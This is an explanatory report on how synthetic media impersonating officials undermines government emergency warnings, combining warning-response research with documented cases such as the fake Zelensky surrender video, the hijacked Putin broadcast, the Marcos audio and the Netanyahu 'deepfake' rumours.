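# Government emergency communication when synthetic media impersonates officials during crises

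## Official warnings, impersonation and the two ways trust can fail

Government emergency communication is the work of warning people about a danger and telling them how to stay safe. Mayors, fire services, weather offices and heads of state do it before and during floods, fires, industrial accidents and attacks. It depends on people believing that a message comes from the authority it names. Generative AI has weakened that belief in two ways. Almost anyone can now fake a video of a governor or a phone call from a fire chief giving orders they never gave, and people who know this may refuse to believe genuine warnings.

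### One warning, from the dam to the household

In an invented case, an engineer at a dam finds water seeping through faster than she has ever seen. She calls the county's emergency manager. He talks to the sheriff and state dam inspectors, decides that the 4,000 people in the town below should leave, and sends an alert to every phone there. The county posts the order on its website and social media accounts, and the sheriff speaks on camera. In one house, a couple read the alert, check the county's website, call the woman's brother, see the man next door loading his car, and drive off forty minutes after the alert arrived.

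Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, reviewed the research with nuclear accidents in mind and divided a warning system into detection, emergency management and public response. They pointed out that a plant's operator has no direct link to the people at risk. State, city or county officials usually stand in between, and they have to decide whether the danger justifies a warning, how to send it and what to ask people to do.

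The dam warning used three kinds of channel, which differ mainly in who can send messages on them. The phone alert went through a closed alert system, where only an alerting authority (a public body authorized to send warnings) can send messages and recipients cannot reply. Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA), the US system that sends short warnings to phones in a chosen area, work this way.

The website, the social media accounts and the press conference are open channels. The county can use them to show a map, take questions and correct a mistake an hour later. But an impersonator can also post from an account with a similar name and the same county seal, and people forward clips of the sheriff without the page where they first appeared.

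The engineer's call to the emergency manager is on a private channel, one that officials use among themselves and the public never sees. Nothing goes out on the other channels until these private calls have happened, and often only one or two people judge whether the caller is genuine. Ordinary telephones fail or are busy in a disaster, so US federal agencies require dedicated lines, radios and special alarms for nuclear plants. Mileti and Peek discuss this equipment as protection against breakdown and congestion. They also report that officials work together better in a crisis if they already know one another, and they suggest sports teams and social events as ways to build those relationships. A good voice imitation can turn some of that familiarity into a weakness, because an emergency manager who recognises the engineer's voice has less reason to ask who is calling.

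### Why people check before they act

The couple's forty minutes are consistent with research on warnings. People have to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it concerns them, decide what to do and then do it, and Mileti and Peek describe them repeating these steps each time new information arrives. Unless the message explains clearly why they must move at once, people may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning. Meanwhile they look for confirmation, which researchers call milling. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) concluded that milling happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. If that is right, a better alert system can shorten milling but will not eliminate it.

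People have sensible reasons for not acting on a warning immediately. A flood warning is hard to believe on a sunny day. Leaving home is disruptive, and people are more likely to follow an instruction to do so if they know the reason and it makes sense to them. Families also want to gather before they leave, which takes time.

In an emergency, people can seek information from a vertical network of government, emergency agencies and reputable media, or a horizontal one of friends, family and neighbours, according to York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*. Most people use both. After Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018, most surveyed residents had looked for more information instead of going straight to shelter, according to the University of Georgia's *Don’t panic*. They turned mostly to social media or major news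 outlets, as Science Focus' *Missile threat?* reported, and officials took 38 minutes to confirm that there was no missile. During Typhoon Ragasa in China, people used comment sections to ask when the storm would land and whether work would stop, and *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* found other commenters sharing safety advice.

On 19 January 2024, French authorities sent a trial tsunami alert to phones along the Mediterranean coast. *A new dataset on milling time and public perception* (Douvinet, Atmani and colleagues, 2024) presents 9,446 completed questionnaires from people who received it. The questions covered the usual checks: calling someone, looking at social networks, visiting the website of the prefecture (the state's local office) and ringing the town hall. To reach the questionnaire, people had to tap a shortened web address in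 the alert, and the researchers conceded that recipients might take it for spam. This should worry designers of alerts, because a genuine message on a closed channel carried one of the signs people have learned to associate with fraud.

An impersonator can exploit people's search for more information without touching the alert system. Phone alerts are short (the limit in the United States is 360 characters, up from 90), so anyone who wants detail has to leave that closed channel for an open one. A fake video of the sheriff cancelling the evacuation only has to be there when they look. People also believe a warning more readily when they hear it repeatedly and from several sources. This habit normally serves them well, but a fake forwarded by twenty neighbours can easily look like twenty sources.

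A fake can also do harm without convincing many people, because conflicting messages are harmful in themselves. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as the authorities had advised to leave. Mileti and Peek cite a survey in which 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Officials can make matters worse by keeping quiet for fear of causing panic. Mileti and Peek's review calls mass panic a myth except in rare conditions, such as a closed room with too little time for everyone to get out. When officials stay silent, people looking for official information find none, and rumours already spread faster than emergency managers can respond, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026).

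Warning researchers have mostly treated milling, in which people seek confirmation before acting, as a delay to cut. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, for instance, Wood, Mileti and colleagues studied whether the wording of a phone alert could reduce it. Once impersonation is a realistic threat, that delay also gives people a chance to catch a fake, and wording that gets them to leave without checking would work just as well in a forged order. How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because none of these studies exposed people to a synthetic official during a real emergency.

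### What an impersonator can copy or seize

The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos made by swapping faces. Its meaning has never quite settled. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 academic papers and found usable definitions in 659, about 95% of which involved transferring one person's identity onto something else. For emergency communication, it is enough to define a deepfake as video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

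Synthetic media can impersonate an official in several ways. In the survey by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a face swap puts one person's face on another's body, while a lip-sync fake changes mainly the mouth in existing footage to fit new audio. Lip-sync fakes are well suited to impersonating officials because the lectern, the flag and the sign-language interpreter can all be genuine. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, needs no picture, so it suits the private channels, where a phone call is normal.

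Forged documents are a cruder form of impersonation. They are letters, orders or advisories that carry an authority's marks but that the authority never issued. People forged them long before AI, which mainly reduces the effort involved. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026) describes an advisory that announced restrictions on trail rides and bonfires and carried state seals, a fabricated signature and a QR code.

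A channel hijack is a different kind of attack, in which someone takes over a genuine broadcast, website or account and uses it to carry a false message, which may or may not be synthetic. The two kinds combine easily. Suppose an intruder steals the password to the county's social media account and posts an AI-made video in which the sheriff announces that the dam is safe. The couple carefully ignore posts from strangers and go to the account they have followed for years, where they find a fake sheriff on a genuine channel. A real official may also have to use an unofficial channel, for example if the power fails and the sheriff has to record his message on a deputy's phone and send it from the deputy's account.

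Cloning a voice now takes little audio, time or money. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio and starts speaking about a tenth of a second after it receives text, fast enough for a conversation. Its licence lets anyone download, run and change it. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, mention a commercial service that offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. The man who used that service to make the fake Biden robocall of January 2024 received $150 for making it.

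Faces are not much harder to fake than voices. AI tools can produce highly realistic video of a person from photos, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AudioLift* (2026) animates a whole head from a single picture and a speech recording, and *UniTalking* (2026) generates lip-synced video with a voice cloned from a brief sample. Both are research systems, but in *Deepfake Technology Unveiled*, Popa, Pallath and colleagues (2025) made realistic fakes with cheap, easy tools already on the market. According to an expert outlook in Fortune (2025), newer models no longer produce the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that once gave fakes away. A single press conference provides more than enough material to fake an official. The main reservation is that people seem to detect complete fake videos more easily than fake audio alone, as the *International AI Safety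 Report 2026* notes. If so, fake phone calls deserve at least as much attention as viral fake videos.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Trust fails when the public or a responder treats a fake official message as genuine (a false acceptance) or a genuine one as fake (a false rejection).

People can die because they disbelieve a real warning or because they believe a fake one. Suppose a video of the sheriff tells a town below a dam to evacuate. If the order is real and a couple stay home because the video looks artificial, they will be there when the dam fails. If the order is fake, residents who obey may lose only an evening, but a malicious fake could also send them down the valley road that the water will take, or fill the road that ambulances need. Responders can make the same two errors. A bus dispatcher could send buses to the wrong town because a caller cloned the emergency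 manager's voice, or send none because they mistook the real manager for a fake.

No fixed level of suspicion is safe, because the right level depends on the harm each mistake would cause. Let p be the couple's estimate of the chance that an order to leave is genuine, R the harm of ignoring a genuine order, and F the harm of obeying a fake one. Leaving is the better bet when p × R > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently, when p > F / (F + R). If ignoring a genuine order is fifty times as bad as a pointless drive, they should leave even if they think the order is only 2% likely to be genuine. If a fake order would send them onto a flooding road, so that F is about as large as R, they should leave only if they think the order is more likely genuine than not. The couple do not know which sort of fake they might be facing, although the person who wrote it does.

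For the same reason, a measure that reduces one error can increase the other. Suppose the county tells residents never to act on a video of an official until they have confirmed it. Fewer people will fall for a fake, but more will still be confirming a real warning when the flood arrives. Advice to obey every official-looking order at once has the opposite effect.

Listening more carefully is not much of a solution. Barrington and colleagues played short clips to 300 people, half of them real voices and half clones, and asked them to tell the two apart. The listeners mistook about 39% of the clones for real voices and about 33% of the real voices for AI. At those rates, someone who thinks a voice is equally likely to be real or cloned, and then judges that it sounds real, should be only about 63% confident that it is. The listeners did not know the speakers, and the clips averaged five seconds.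 People did better with longer clips, and an emergency manager might also do better with the voice of a colleague he knows. The experiment did not vary how suspicious the listeners were, so it measured both errors but not how one rises as the other falls.

One error can also lead to the other. In a fictional exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023), false videos about a radiation release cause some people to flee Denver and others, who fear exposure, to fill the emergency rooms. Fire, police and federal specialists then find no sign of radiation, but many residents doubt the readings and demand proof that the videos are fake. The scenario shows only what planners thought plausible, but it is consistent with Mileti and Peek's observation that people who suspect a source of lying may stop believing it altogether. The same doubt gives dishonest officials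 the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to call genuine evidence fake.

The research on false alarms is more encouraging. Trust in the warning system survives when authorities explain why an alarm was false, and Mileti and Peek report that the explanation can leave people better prepared for the next warning. But those false alarms were honest mistakes by the authorities, and people may react differently to an impostor.

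To reduce both errors at once, people need better evidence before the floodwater arrives. If the couple had a county telephone number on their fridge, they could ring and ask whether the order is real. This works for one household, but if the whole town rings in the same ten minutes, the line will be engaged and the couple will again have only the sheriff's face on a phone to judge by.

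## Recorded impersonations of officials in wars and disasters

Most recorded fakes of officials come from wars, and very few come from floods, fires or storms. The best-documented ones imitate presidents, who appear in hours of footage that can be copied and who can give orders to an army. More broadly, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre, has counted at least 15 crises with various AI-related information threats.

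### The Zelensky surrender video, March 2022

Ukrainian officials described this fake two weeks before it appeared. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukrainian intelligence warned that a deepfake was coming, according to *Deepfakes are Russia's new 'weapon of war'*. A government communications centre asked its Facebook followers to imagine President Volodymyr Zelensky on television announcing a surrender. In the post, which IFLScience quotes, the centre said the video would be made with machine learning to cause panic and get troops to retreat, and that such videos were almost impossible to tell from real ones. The military intelligence agency also released a video on the subject that month, Michigan Public (2022) reported.

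On 16 March hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and used its news ticker to run messages in Zelensky's name. The messages urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that he had fled Kyiv, according to *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. Hackers also placed a deepfake about a minute long on a Ukrainian news website. Cluley's *Deepfake President Zelensky calls on Ukraine to surrender, as TV station hacked* (2022) describes a false Zelensky behind a podium, announcing that he has decided to "return Donbas", a region in eastern Ukraine, and advising soldiers to go home to their families.

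Reports disagree about whether the video went out on television. IFLScience reported that it did, but the channel's own notice, as translated in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), mentions only the ticker and a website called Today. Digital Watch's *Deepfake of Zelenskyy tells Ukrainian troops to ‘surrender’* gives a similar version. If the channel is right, television viewers saw a line of text that a hacker could have typed without AI, and the deepfake reached its audience online. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted a copy, and the file's metadata showed that it had been created only two hours earlier. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, shared the message. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the video.

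Zelensky replied the same day with a short video posted on Facebook. He called the messages a childish provocation and said that if he could ask anyone to lay down their arms, it would be the Russian military, who should go home, because the Ukrainians were already home. Futurism quotes the reply, in which he also addressed the claim that he had fled. None of these reports gives the number of minutes between the fake and the reply.

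The fake failed with Ukrainians, who ridiculed it, but the reason is less clear. The head was too big for the body, and the journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh ranked it among the worst deepfakes he had seen. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that it failed because the video was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply fast. The early warning is a third possible reason, and a single case cannot separate the three. The warning had also prepared people for a nearly perfect imitation, but the actual video was crude enough to fail without any warning.

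That warning carried a risk that never materialised. If Zelensky had really needed to announce a ceasefire on television in late March, soldiers would have had good reason to keep fighting, because the government had prepared them to disbelieve almost exactly that broadcast.

A denial does little to persuade people who already distrust the person making it. Even after Zelensky's denial, DFRLab found Russian commenters who guessed that he had posted the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

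Within days, a fake video of Putin announcing surrender was circulating too. Its maker had used lip-syncing to alter Putin's mouth in a genuine Kremlin video of 21 February, according to Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender*. Serhii Sternenko, who shared the fake on Twitter, admitted only in a second post that it wasn't real, and boasted that it was better made than the Zelensky one.

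### The Putin emergency address, June 2023

On Monday 5 June 2023, radio stations in the Russian regions of Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, all on the Ukrainian border, broadcast what sounded like an emergency speech by Vladimir Putin. The voice said that Ukrainian troops had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions, and that these were now under martial law. It advised residents to evacuate deeper into Russia and promised a general mobilisation, according to Meduza's *Putin’s ‘martial law’ address broadcast in 3 Russian regions* (2023). The speech named only one of the three regions where it aired, Belgorod, so much of the audience heard evacuation advice meant for other regions.

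Intruders aired the speech by hijacking the broadcaster Mir. TASS's *Hack into Mir TV, Mir Radio illegal, broadcasting restored* reports Mir's statement that they replaced its television and radio news from 12:41 to 13:18. Those 37 minutes are about as long as officials in Hawaii took to correct their false missile alert in 2018. The figure may be too low, because Mir had an interest in making the break-in look short and TASS is a Russian state agency. The speech remained available after the hijack ended because people posted recordings of it on Telegram.

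It is uncertain whether AI was used to make the fake Putin radio address. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) calls the voice "likely" artificial, while RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says Putin Mobilization Announcement Broadcast On Radio Stations Was 'Fake'* refers only to a voice similar to Putin's. A good mimic could have recorded it. The difference hardly matters to a listener in Belgorod, because the speech aired on a station they already used.

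Regional governments, which were closest to the audience, may have been the first to respond publicly. Officials in Belgorod and Voronezh blamed hackers who wanted to sow panic and insisted that there was no cause for concern. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the messages "utterly fake", but according to RFE/RL he did so hours after the broadcast. The regional officials' reassurance was arguably a mistake, because shells and drones had been hitting the border regions for days. Denying a false evacuation order by telling people that all is well may make them slower to leave when the next order is genuine.

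The same shelling makes the effect of the speech almost impossible to measure. According to DW, a number of people had been evacuated from areas near the border in the preceding days. Anyone in Belgorod who prepared to leave that afternoon might have been reacting to the speech, the shelling, or neighbours who had already left. RFE/RL reported that the authorities introduced neither martial law nor a mass evacuation, but that does not show what listeners did in the hours before Peskov spoke.

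### Fakes that could mislead another government

In April 2024 a recording circulated in the Philippines in which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. seemed to tell his forces to retaliate against China if necessary. *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (Zagrusvon, 2025), a dissertation at Auckland University of Technology, gives the fullest reconstruction. The clip was a slideshow of Chinese vessels and the Philippine coast guard, with a synthetic voice imitating Marcos. The voice also promised an investigation into a "gentleman's agreement" between Marcos's predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, and China, and called the affair treason. Listeners who knew Philippine politics would have recognised the dispute.

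The clip appeared on a YouTube channel called Dapat Balita and involved no hacking. Both the video and the channel later disappeared, so Zagrusvon had to estimate the upload time from news reports, surviving online traces and viewing statistics gathered by outside companies. The Presidential Communications Office published its first denial on Facebook at 20:31 on 23 April. Zagrusvon estimates that the clip could first have been available three to four days earlier, around 19 or 20 April. Large Philippine news organisations repeated the denial within hours. Account closures, takedowns on other platforms and official investigations became visible later.

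The three-to-four-day delay is not directly comparable with Zelensky's same-day answer. Zagrusvon counts from the estimated upload, and a new clip can go a day or two with hardly any listeners, so officials may not have known about the recording for part of that time. The office also coordinated its response with the communications ministry, the National Security Council, a cybersecurity committee and private companies, which may account for some of the remaining delay. Either way, someone who heard the clip on the second day had no official statement to check it against.

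Zagrusvon also found no sign that YouTube viewers saw a label or warning on the clip. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the page was deleted and any label would probably have disappeared with it.

The YouTube recording was unlikely to move a ship directly, because Philippine captains take orders from their superiors. It could more plausibly have misled people in Beijing, or Filipinos who wanted an attack, into believing that Manila had authorised one. Between 11 and 22 April, the Philippines was busy with high-level diplomacy and preparations for Balikatan, a large military exercise with the United States. Zagrusvon argues that a presidential order to act in disputed waters was believable under those conditions and could have had serious consequences. The dissertation includes a picture of a confrontation between China and the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal after the clip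 had spread, but the two countries had disputed those waters for years, so the sequence alone does not show that the clip caused the confrontation.

The danger of misleading another government was greater in May 2025, during a military standoff between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, describes a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which circulated alongside AI-made satellite images and fake footage of strikes. Beaty warns that such posts could have raised the risk of escalation before anyone debunked them, but gives no figures for the clip's spread and no example of either government acting on it. Military staffs have their own ways to check whether an adversary has raised its nuclear readiness, but they may not have much time to use them.

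A fake video from the same standoff seemed to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting that the country had lost aircraft. This kind of claim is especially hard to deny convincingly. Russians could see for themselves that nobody had imposed martial law, but ordinary people cannot count a foreign air force's planes. A military that had really lost some might well deny it too, so the spokesman's denial would prove little. Better proof would have been footage of the original press conference that the forger altered, if there was one, or the video's absence from every official record of that day's briefings.

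### Lesser officials and smaller claims in Ukraine

In most later fakes, Ukrainian officials have appeared to ask for less than immediate surrender. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, examined a deepfake in which the official Rostyslav Shurma appeared to urge peace on Russia's terms. The face did not match the voice, and the Ukrainian speech repeatedly included Russian phrases. Another clip, on Telegram, Facebook, X and Instagram, seemed to show Ruslan Stefanchuk, the speaker of parliament, announcing that only families with men in the armed forces would get heating. He supposedly added that the wives of draft dodgers could keep warm from their husbands. Ukrinform's *Russian fake news* reported that AI had generated the whole video.

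In July 2026, a TikTok video aimed at residents of Ukraine's Sumy region, on the Russian border, showed a supposed official claiming that nobody was repairing critical infrastructure after Russian attacks. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body, called the clip an AI fake, according to LB.ua's *Росія продовжує у TikTok інформаційну операцію проти жителів Сумщини* (2026). LB.ua puts the word for "official" in quotation marks, which may mean that the clip showed an invented official rather than a real one. That would put it outside the strict definition of a deepfake, but it could still deceive viewers in a small town who know that the region has an official in charge of repairs but don't know the official's face.

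Claims about heating and repairs are closer to what emergency managers deal with than claims of capitulation, though they sound minor by comparison. People in a shelled town decide whether to stay for the winter partly on what they hear about power and heat, so a false statement that repairs have stopped could push them to leave without an evacuation order.

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the clips received about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The view count doesn't show how many people watched, how many of them were Ukrainian, or whether the clips persuaded them, and Telegram channels of this kind have many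 readers who already favour Russia. gen-ai.news argues that the clips could do harm without fooling everyone, by making people doubt what the same politicians say later. This worry is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on the people who watched these clips.

For a forger, a lawmaker is in some ways a better target than a president. Individual members of parliament hold unpopular opinions, so a call for talks is less surprising from one of them, and they usually have fewer followers to send a denial to.

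Forgers have also altered people other than the speaker. In one clip, they changed the sign-language interpreter's movements in a genuine Kyiv24 broadcast of a Zelensky speech, according to UNN. The channel denied that the clip was authentic. Some deaf viewers depend entirely on the interpreter, and most hearing viewers cannot check the signs, so a forgery like this could give deaf viewers a false order without hearing viewers noticing.

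Some fakes of this sort do not impersonate a real person. On 7 May 2026, a Facebook page posted an AI-made video of a Ukrainian soldier who said he had not been home for two years and wondered whether his sacrifice was necessary. Euromaidan Press counted more than 915,000 views, about seven times as many as the two lawmakers received, though over a different period and on a different platform. The soldier's uniform gave him some authority, but he did not exist, so no one could come forward to deny the words.

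### Disasters: forged notices and invented waves

The nearest recent American case is a forged advisory in the name of Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, though it did not involve a disaster. It announced invented restrictions on outdoor events, starting on 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Public Safety warned that the advisory was an AI-generated fake with no legal force. According to Bureau of AI, the department asked people not to share it or scan its QR code, and to check announcements through official state channels. SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported the warning on 2 December. The forger's identity, tool and purpose remain unknown. The date the advisory first appeared is also unknown, so it is unclear how quickly the department responded. The QR code suggests that the forger may have wanted clicks or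 personal details more than compliance with the restrictions.

Someone had already forged a letter from the same governor during a real emergency, the Covid-19 pandemic. In September 2020, a letter on Facebook appeared to say that Mississippians would no longer have to wear masks from 1 October. The genuine order was due to expire on 30 September, and Reeves had not yet announced whether he would extend it, which left room for a plausible forgery. PolitiFact checked a Facebook post of 26 September, and the state's emergency management agency called the letter fake on Twitter the next day. Nothing suggests that the forger used AI.

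Most AI fakes from natural disasters show events and don't impersonate anyone. Beaty recounts that when phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts in July 2025, AI-made videos of giant waves appeared within minutes, and many gained millions of views. He lists similar images from the Los Angeles fires, the Texas floods and Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Such fakes can frighten people or waste responders' time, but unlike with impersonations, officials can respond by saying what is actually happening, without having to prove who they are.

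Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave users false information that the tsunami alerts had been cancelled. Nobody had impersonated a warning centre, but people deciding whether to leave high ground would have received the same false information as from a fake official.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out footage and characters that do not imitate an authority. The 2020 letter apparently involved no AI, but the table includes it because it is the clearest forgery from a public emergency.

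| Authority imitated | False message | Route and known spread | First official reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor Tate Reeves, September 2020 | No masks required from October | Letter on Facebook | Emergency agency, a day after the post that PolitiFact checked |
| President Zelensky, March 2022 | Lay down your arms | Hijacked ticker and news website, then Telegram and VKontakte | Zelensky himself, the same day |
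| President Putin, June 2023 | Martial law, evacuation, mobilisation | Hijacked radio and television for 37 minutes, by Mir's account | Regional governments and a spokesman, the same day |
| President Marcos, April 2024 | Retaliate against China if necessary | YouTube slideshow | President's office, three to four days after the estimated upload |
| Pakistani commander, May 2025 | Nuclear alert | Audio on social media | Timing not established |
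| Pakistan's military spokesman, May 2025 | Aircraft losses | Video on social media | Timing not established |
| "Official" in Sumy region, July 2026 | No repairs after attacks | TikTok | State disinformation centre, interval not established |
| Two Ukrainian lawmakers, August 2026 | Surrender and peace talks | Telegram, about 130,000 views in two weeks | None reported |
| Governor Tate Reeves, December 2026 | Limits on outdoor events | Document on social media | Department of Public Safety, interval not established |

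Only the Zelensky and Putin fakes used a hijacked channel. In both cases, much of the effect that people tend to credit to AI came from the break-in, which supplied an audience and a familiar setting. In Ukraine, the part that reached television was text.

A hijack also has a drawback for the attacker, because the channel's owner is likely to notice. Mir could cut off the intruders, restore its own programmes and tell the same audience what had happened. The Marcos recording, by contrast, was on a stranger's YouTube channel, where the president's staff had no reason to look, and the people who heard it did not necessarily follow the president's office on Facebook. This may partly explain why the replies to the two hijacks came within hours and the reply to the Marcos fake took days, although three cases are far too few to establish a rule.

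Several of the forgers released their fakes when the real authority might have said something similar. Russian troops were advancing on Ukrainian cities when the fake Zelensky announced a surrender. Belgorod was under fire when the fake Putin ordered an evacuation, and Mississippi's mask order was due to expire within days when the forgery there appeared. To anticipate the next fake, officials could start by listing the announcements the public already half expects.

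The quality of an imitation seems a poor guide to the damage it might do. The Zelensky video was widely ridiculed, but the hijacked ticker used only text, and the Mississippi letter relied only on a governor's name. The Decoder warned in 2022 that a few more hours of work would have made the Zelensky fake much better, and the tools have improved much since then. Governments therefore can't count on ridicule as a defence against fakes.

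Not every authority can copy Zelensky's reply. He was alive, free, online and among the most recognisable people in the world that month. A sheriff in a flooded county may have no signal, and residents who have never seen the sheriff cannot tell whether a video denial is any more genuine than the fake. Governments can also make their own denials less credible. Beaty notes that official channels in recent conflicts have themselves posted AI-made falsehoods, sometimes on purpose.

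### Whether anyone acted on them

There is very little evidence that any of these fakes changed what people did. The reports mostly record that a fake existed, where it appeared and who denied it. They contain no count of Ukrainian soldiers who left their posts on 16 March, no traffic figures for the roads out of Belgorod, and no survey of Filipinos who heard the fake Marcos audio.

The two firmest statements about the Zelensky video's effect contradict each other. OECD's *Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the video caused panic. The entry discloses that AI wrote this summary, which offers no evidence of panic. The Decoder concluded that the fake did no damage, which is more likely and fits the ridicule that DFRLab saw. But this is an outside judgement rather than a measurement, since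 people who mock a video online are not a representative sample of everyone who saw the ticker.

The clearest example of someone treating a fake as genuine comes from Russian state television. VOA reported that a guest named Isayev, on the talk show *60 Minutes*, accused Donald Trump of rudely threatening Putin with the fate of Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader whom a mob killed in 2011. The words came from a deepfake that Ukrainian bloggers had made and shared on Telegram. Isayev may have believed it or simply found the quotation useful. His complaint gave the false words a large new audience on national television, but it did not lead to any evacuation, surrender or missile launch.

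Some large effects can be ruled out, because reporters and rival governments would almost certainly have noticed if Ukrainian brigades had surrendered on a false order or Belgorod had emptied in an afternoon. News reports would not have captured smaller effects, such as a few families driving away or a few people later ignoring a genuine instruction because they remembered the hoax.

The record is also skewed, and it is hard to know in which direction. Fakes of presidents attract fact-checkers, while a deepfake of a fire chief on a local Facebook page might deceive a few residents and then disappear when someone deletes the post. Even the Marcos clip, which alarmed a government, survives only in copies and descriptions. But databases and news sites also collect many fakes that hardly anyone watched, so a long list of incidents can make impersonation look more effective than it has been.

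Researchers could learn more from surveys like those that followed the French trial tsunami alert and Hawaii's false missile warning. Within a few days of the fake Putin speech, they could have asked people in Belgorod whether they heard it, whom they called and whether they packed. Comparing districts within reach of the hijacked stations with neighbouring districts out of reach would have helped to separate the effects of the speech from those of the shelling. Nobody appears to have done such a survey for any of the cases in the table.

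Small effects matter to an emergency manager. In the invented town of 4,000 below the dam, a fake that persuaded one resident in a hundred to stay would leave 40 people in the path of the water. A reporter who saw the other 3,960 leave would probably write that the hoax had failed.

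## When a genuine official is taken for a fake

In March 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, tried to prove that he was not a deepfake. He appeared in four genuine videos in six days, and after each one people online insisted that the footage was AI-made. Many of them took the supposed fakery as proof that he was dead.

### Netanyahu's four videos

The rumour that Netanyahu had died started before the videos. On 9 March, in the second week of the war between Iran and the US and Israel, posts claimed that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. Two American envoys cancelled a visit to Israel, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. That day an AI-made clip showed a man resembling him lying on a heap of rubble. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, lists these events and finds no credible evidence of a death in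 any of them. But Netanyahu had not given a press briefing since the war began, so the rumour could spread more easily.

Netanyahu spoke by video on 12 March. Someone froze a low-resolution frame in which the bulge of his palm, below the little finger, looked like a sixth finger. Extra fingers were once a well-known flaw of AI images, so people concluded that the video was AI-made and that Netanyahu must be dead. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one post making this argument drew nearly five million views. Fact-checkers quickly explained the illusion. The inference was weak anyway, because newer image generators have largely stopped producing extra fingers.

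On 13 March the chatbot Grok told X users that the hand clearly had six fingers and that its searches had found no matching original from any mainstream outlet (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). A forged official statement also helped persuade people that the genuine prime minister was a fake. The same day, an X account called "The Kremlin" posted an apparent screenshot from the Israeli prime minister's office, which described the rumours as unconfirmed and said that staff were trying to contact him. Tuquero found only one version of the screenshot and no news organisation that had reported such a post.

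In the second video, posted on 15 March, Netanyahu ordered coffee at the Sataf café in Jerusalem, joked about his death and held up both hands. Viewers objected that the coffee did not move, that his pocket seemed to jump and that the till showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too. The café then published its own pictures of the visit, and two researchers at Northwestern University read the date on the till as 2026.

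In the third video, on 16 March, he chatted with people outdoors. A ring on his finger vanished in some frames, almost certainly because of compression or a low frame rate. Citing the ring, users called the footage fake in a note they attached through Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections. The Hebrew caption translates roughly as "keeping to the guidelines and winning together", so the post was apparently also a reminder to follow wartime safety instructions. Anyone who believed the note had a reason to dismiss that reminder too.

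On 17 March Netanyahu walked down a hallway with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said the president had sent him to check that Netanyahu was okay. Sceptics compared Netanyahu's ears with those in older photographs.

A monitoring tool found the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That total must include posts that mocked or corrected the claim, and it does not measure how many Israelis believed it.

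### Why more footage did not help

Tal Hagin, an analyst of wartime information who spoke to Chowdhury, blamed confirmation bias. When someone showed the doubters that the sixth finger was an illusion, they moved to the next oddity without reconsidering the rest. Social media platforms compress video heavily, which creates plenty of oddities, so each new clip gave people more frames to search.

Some of the doubt was also consistent on its own terms. Suppose a viewer suspects that the government is hiding a death behind an AI double. After a new video, the viewer's odds that Netanyahu is alive should be the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

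P(this video | he is alive) / P(this video | he is dead)

If the viewer thinks a cover-up would produce equally good footage, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the video doesn't change the viewer's belief. If the viewer also thinks, wrongly, that a vanishing ring is more likely in AI footage than in ordinary compressed footage, the ratio falls below 1 and the video makes the viewer more confident that Netanyahu is dead. A fifth video from the same account would not have corrected these mistaken estimates.

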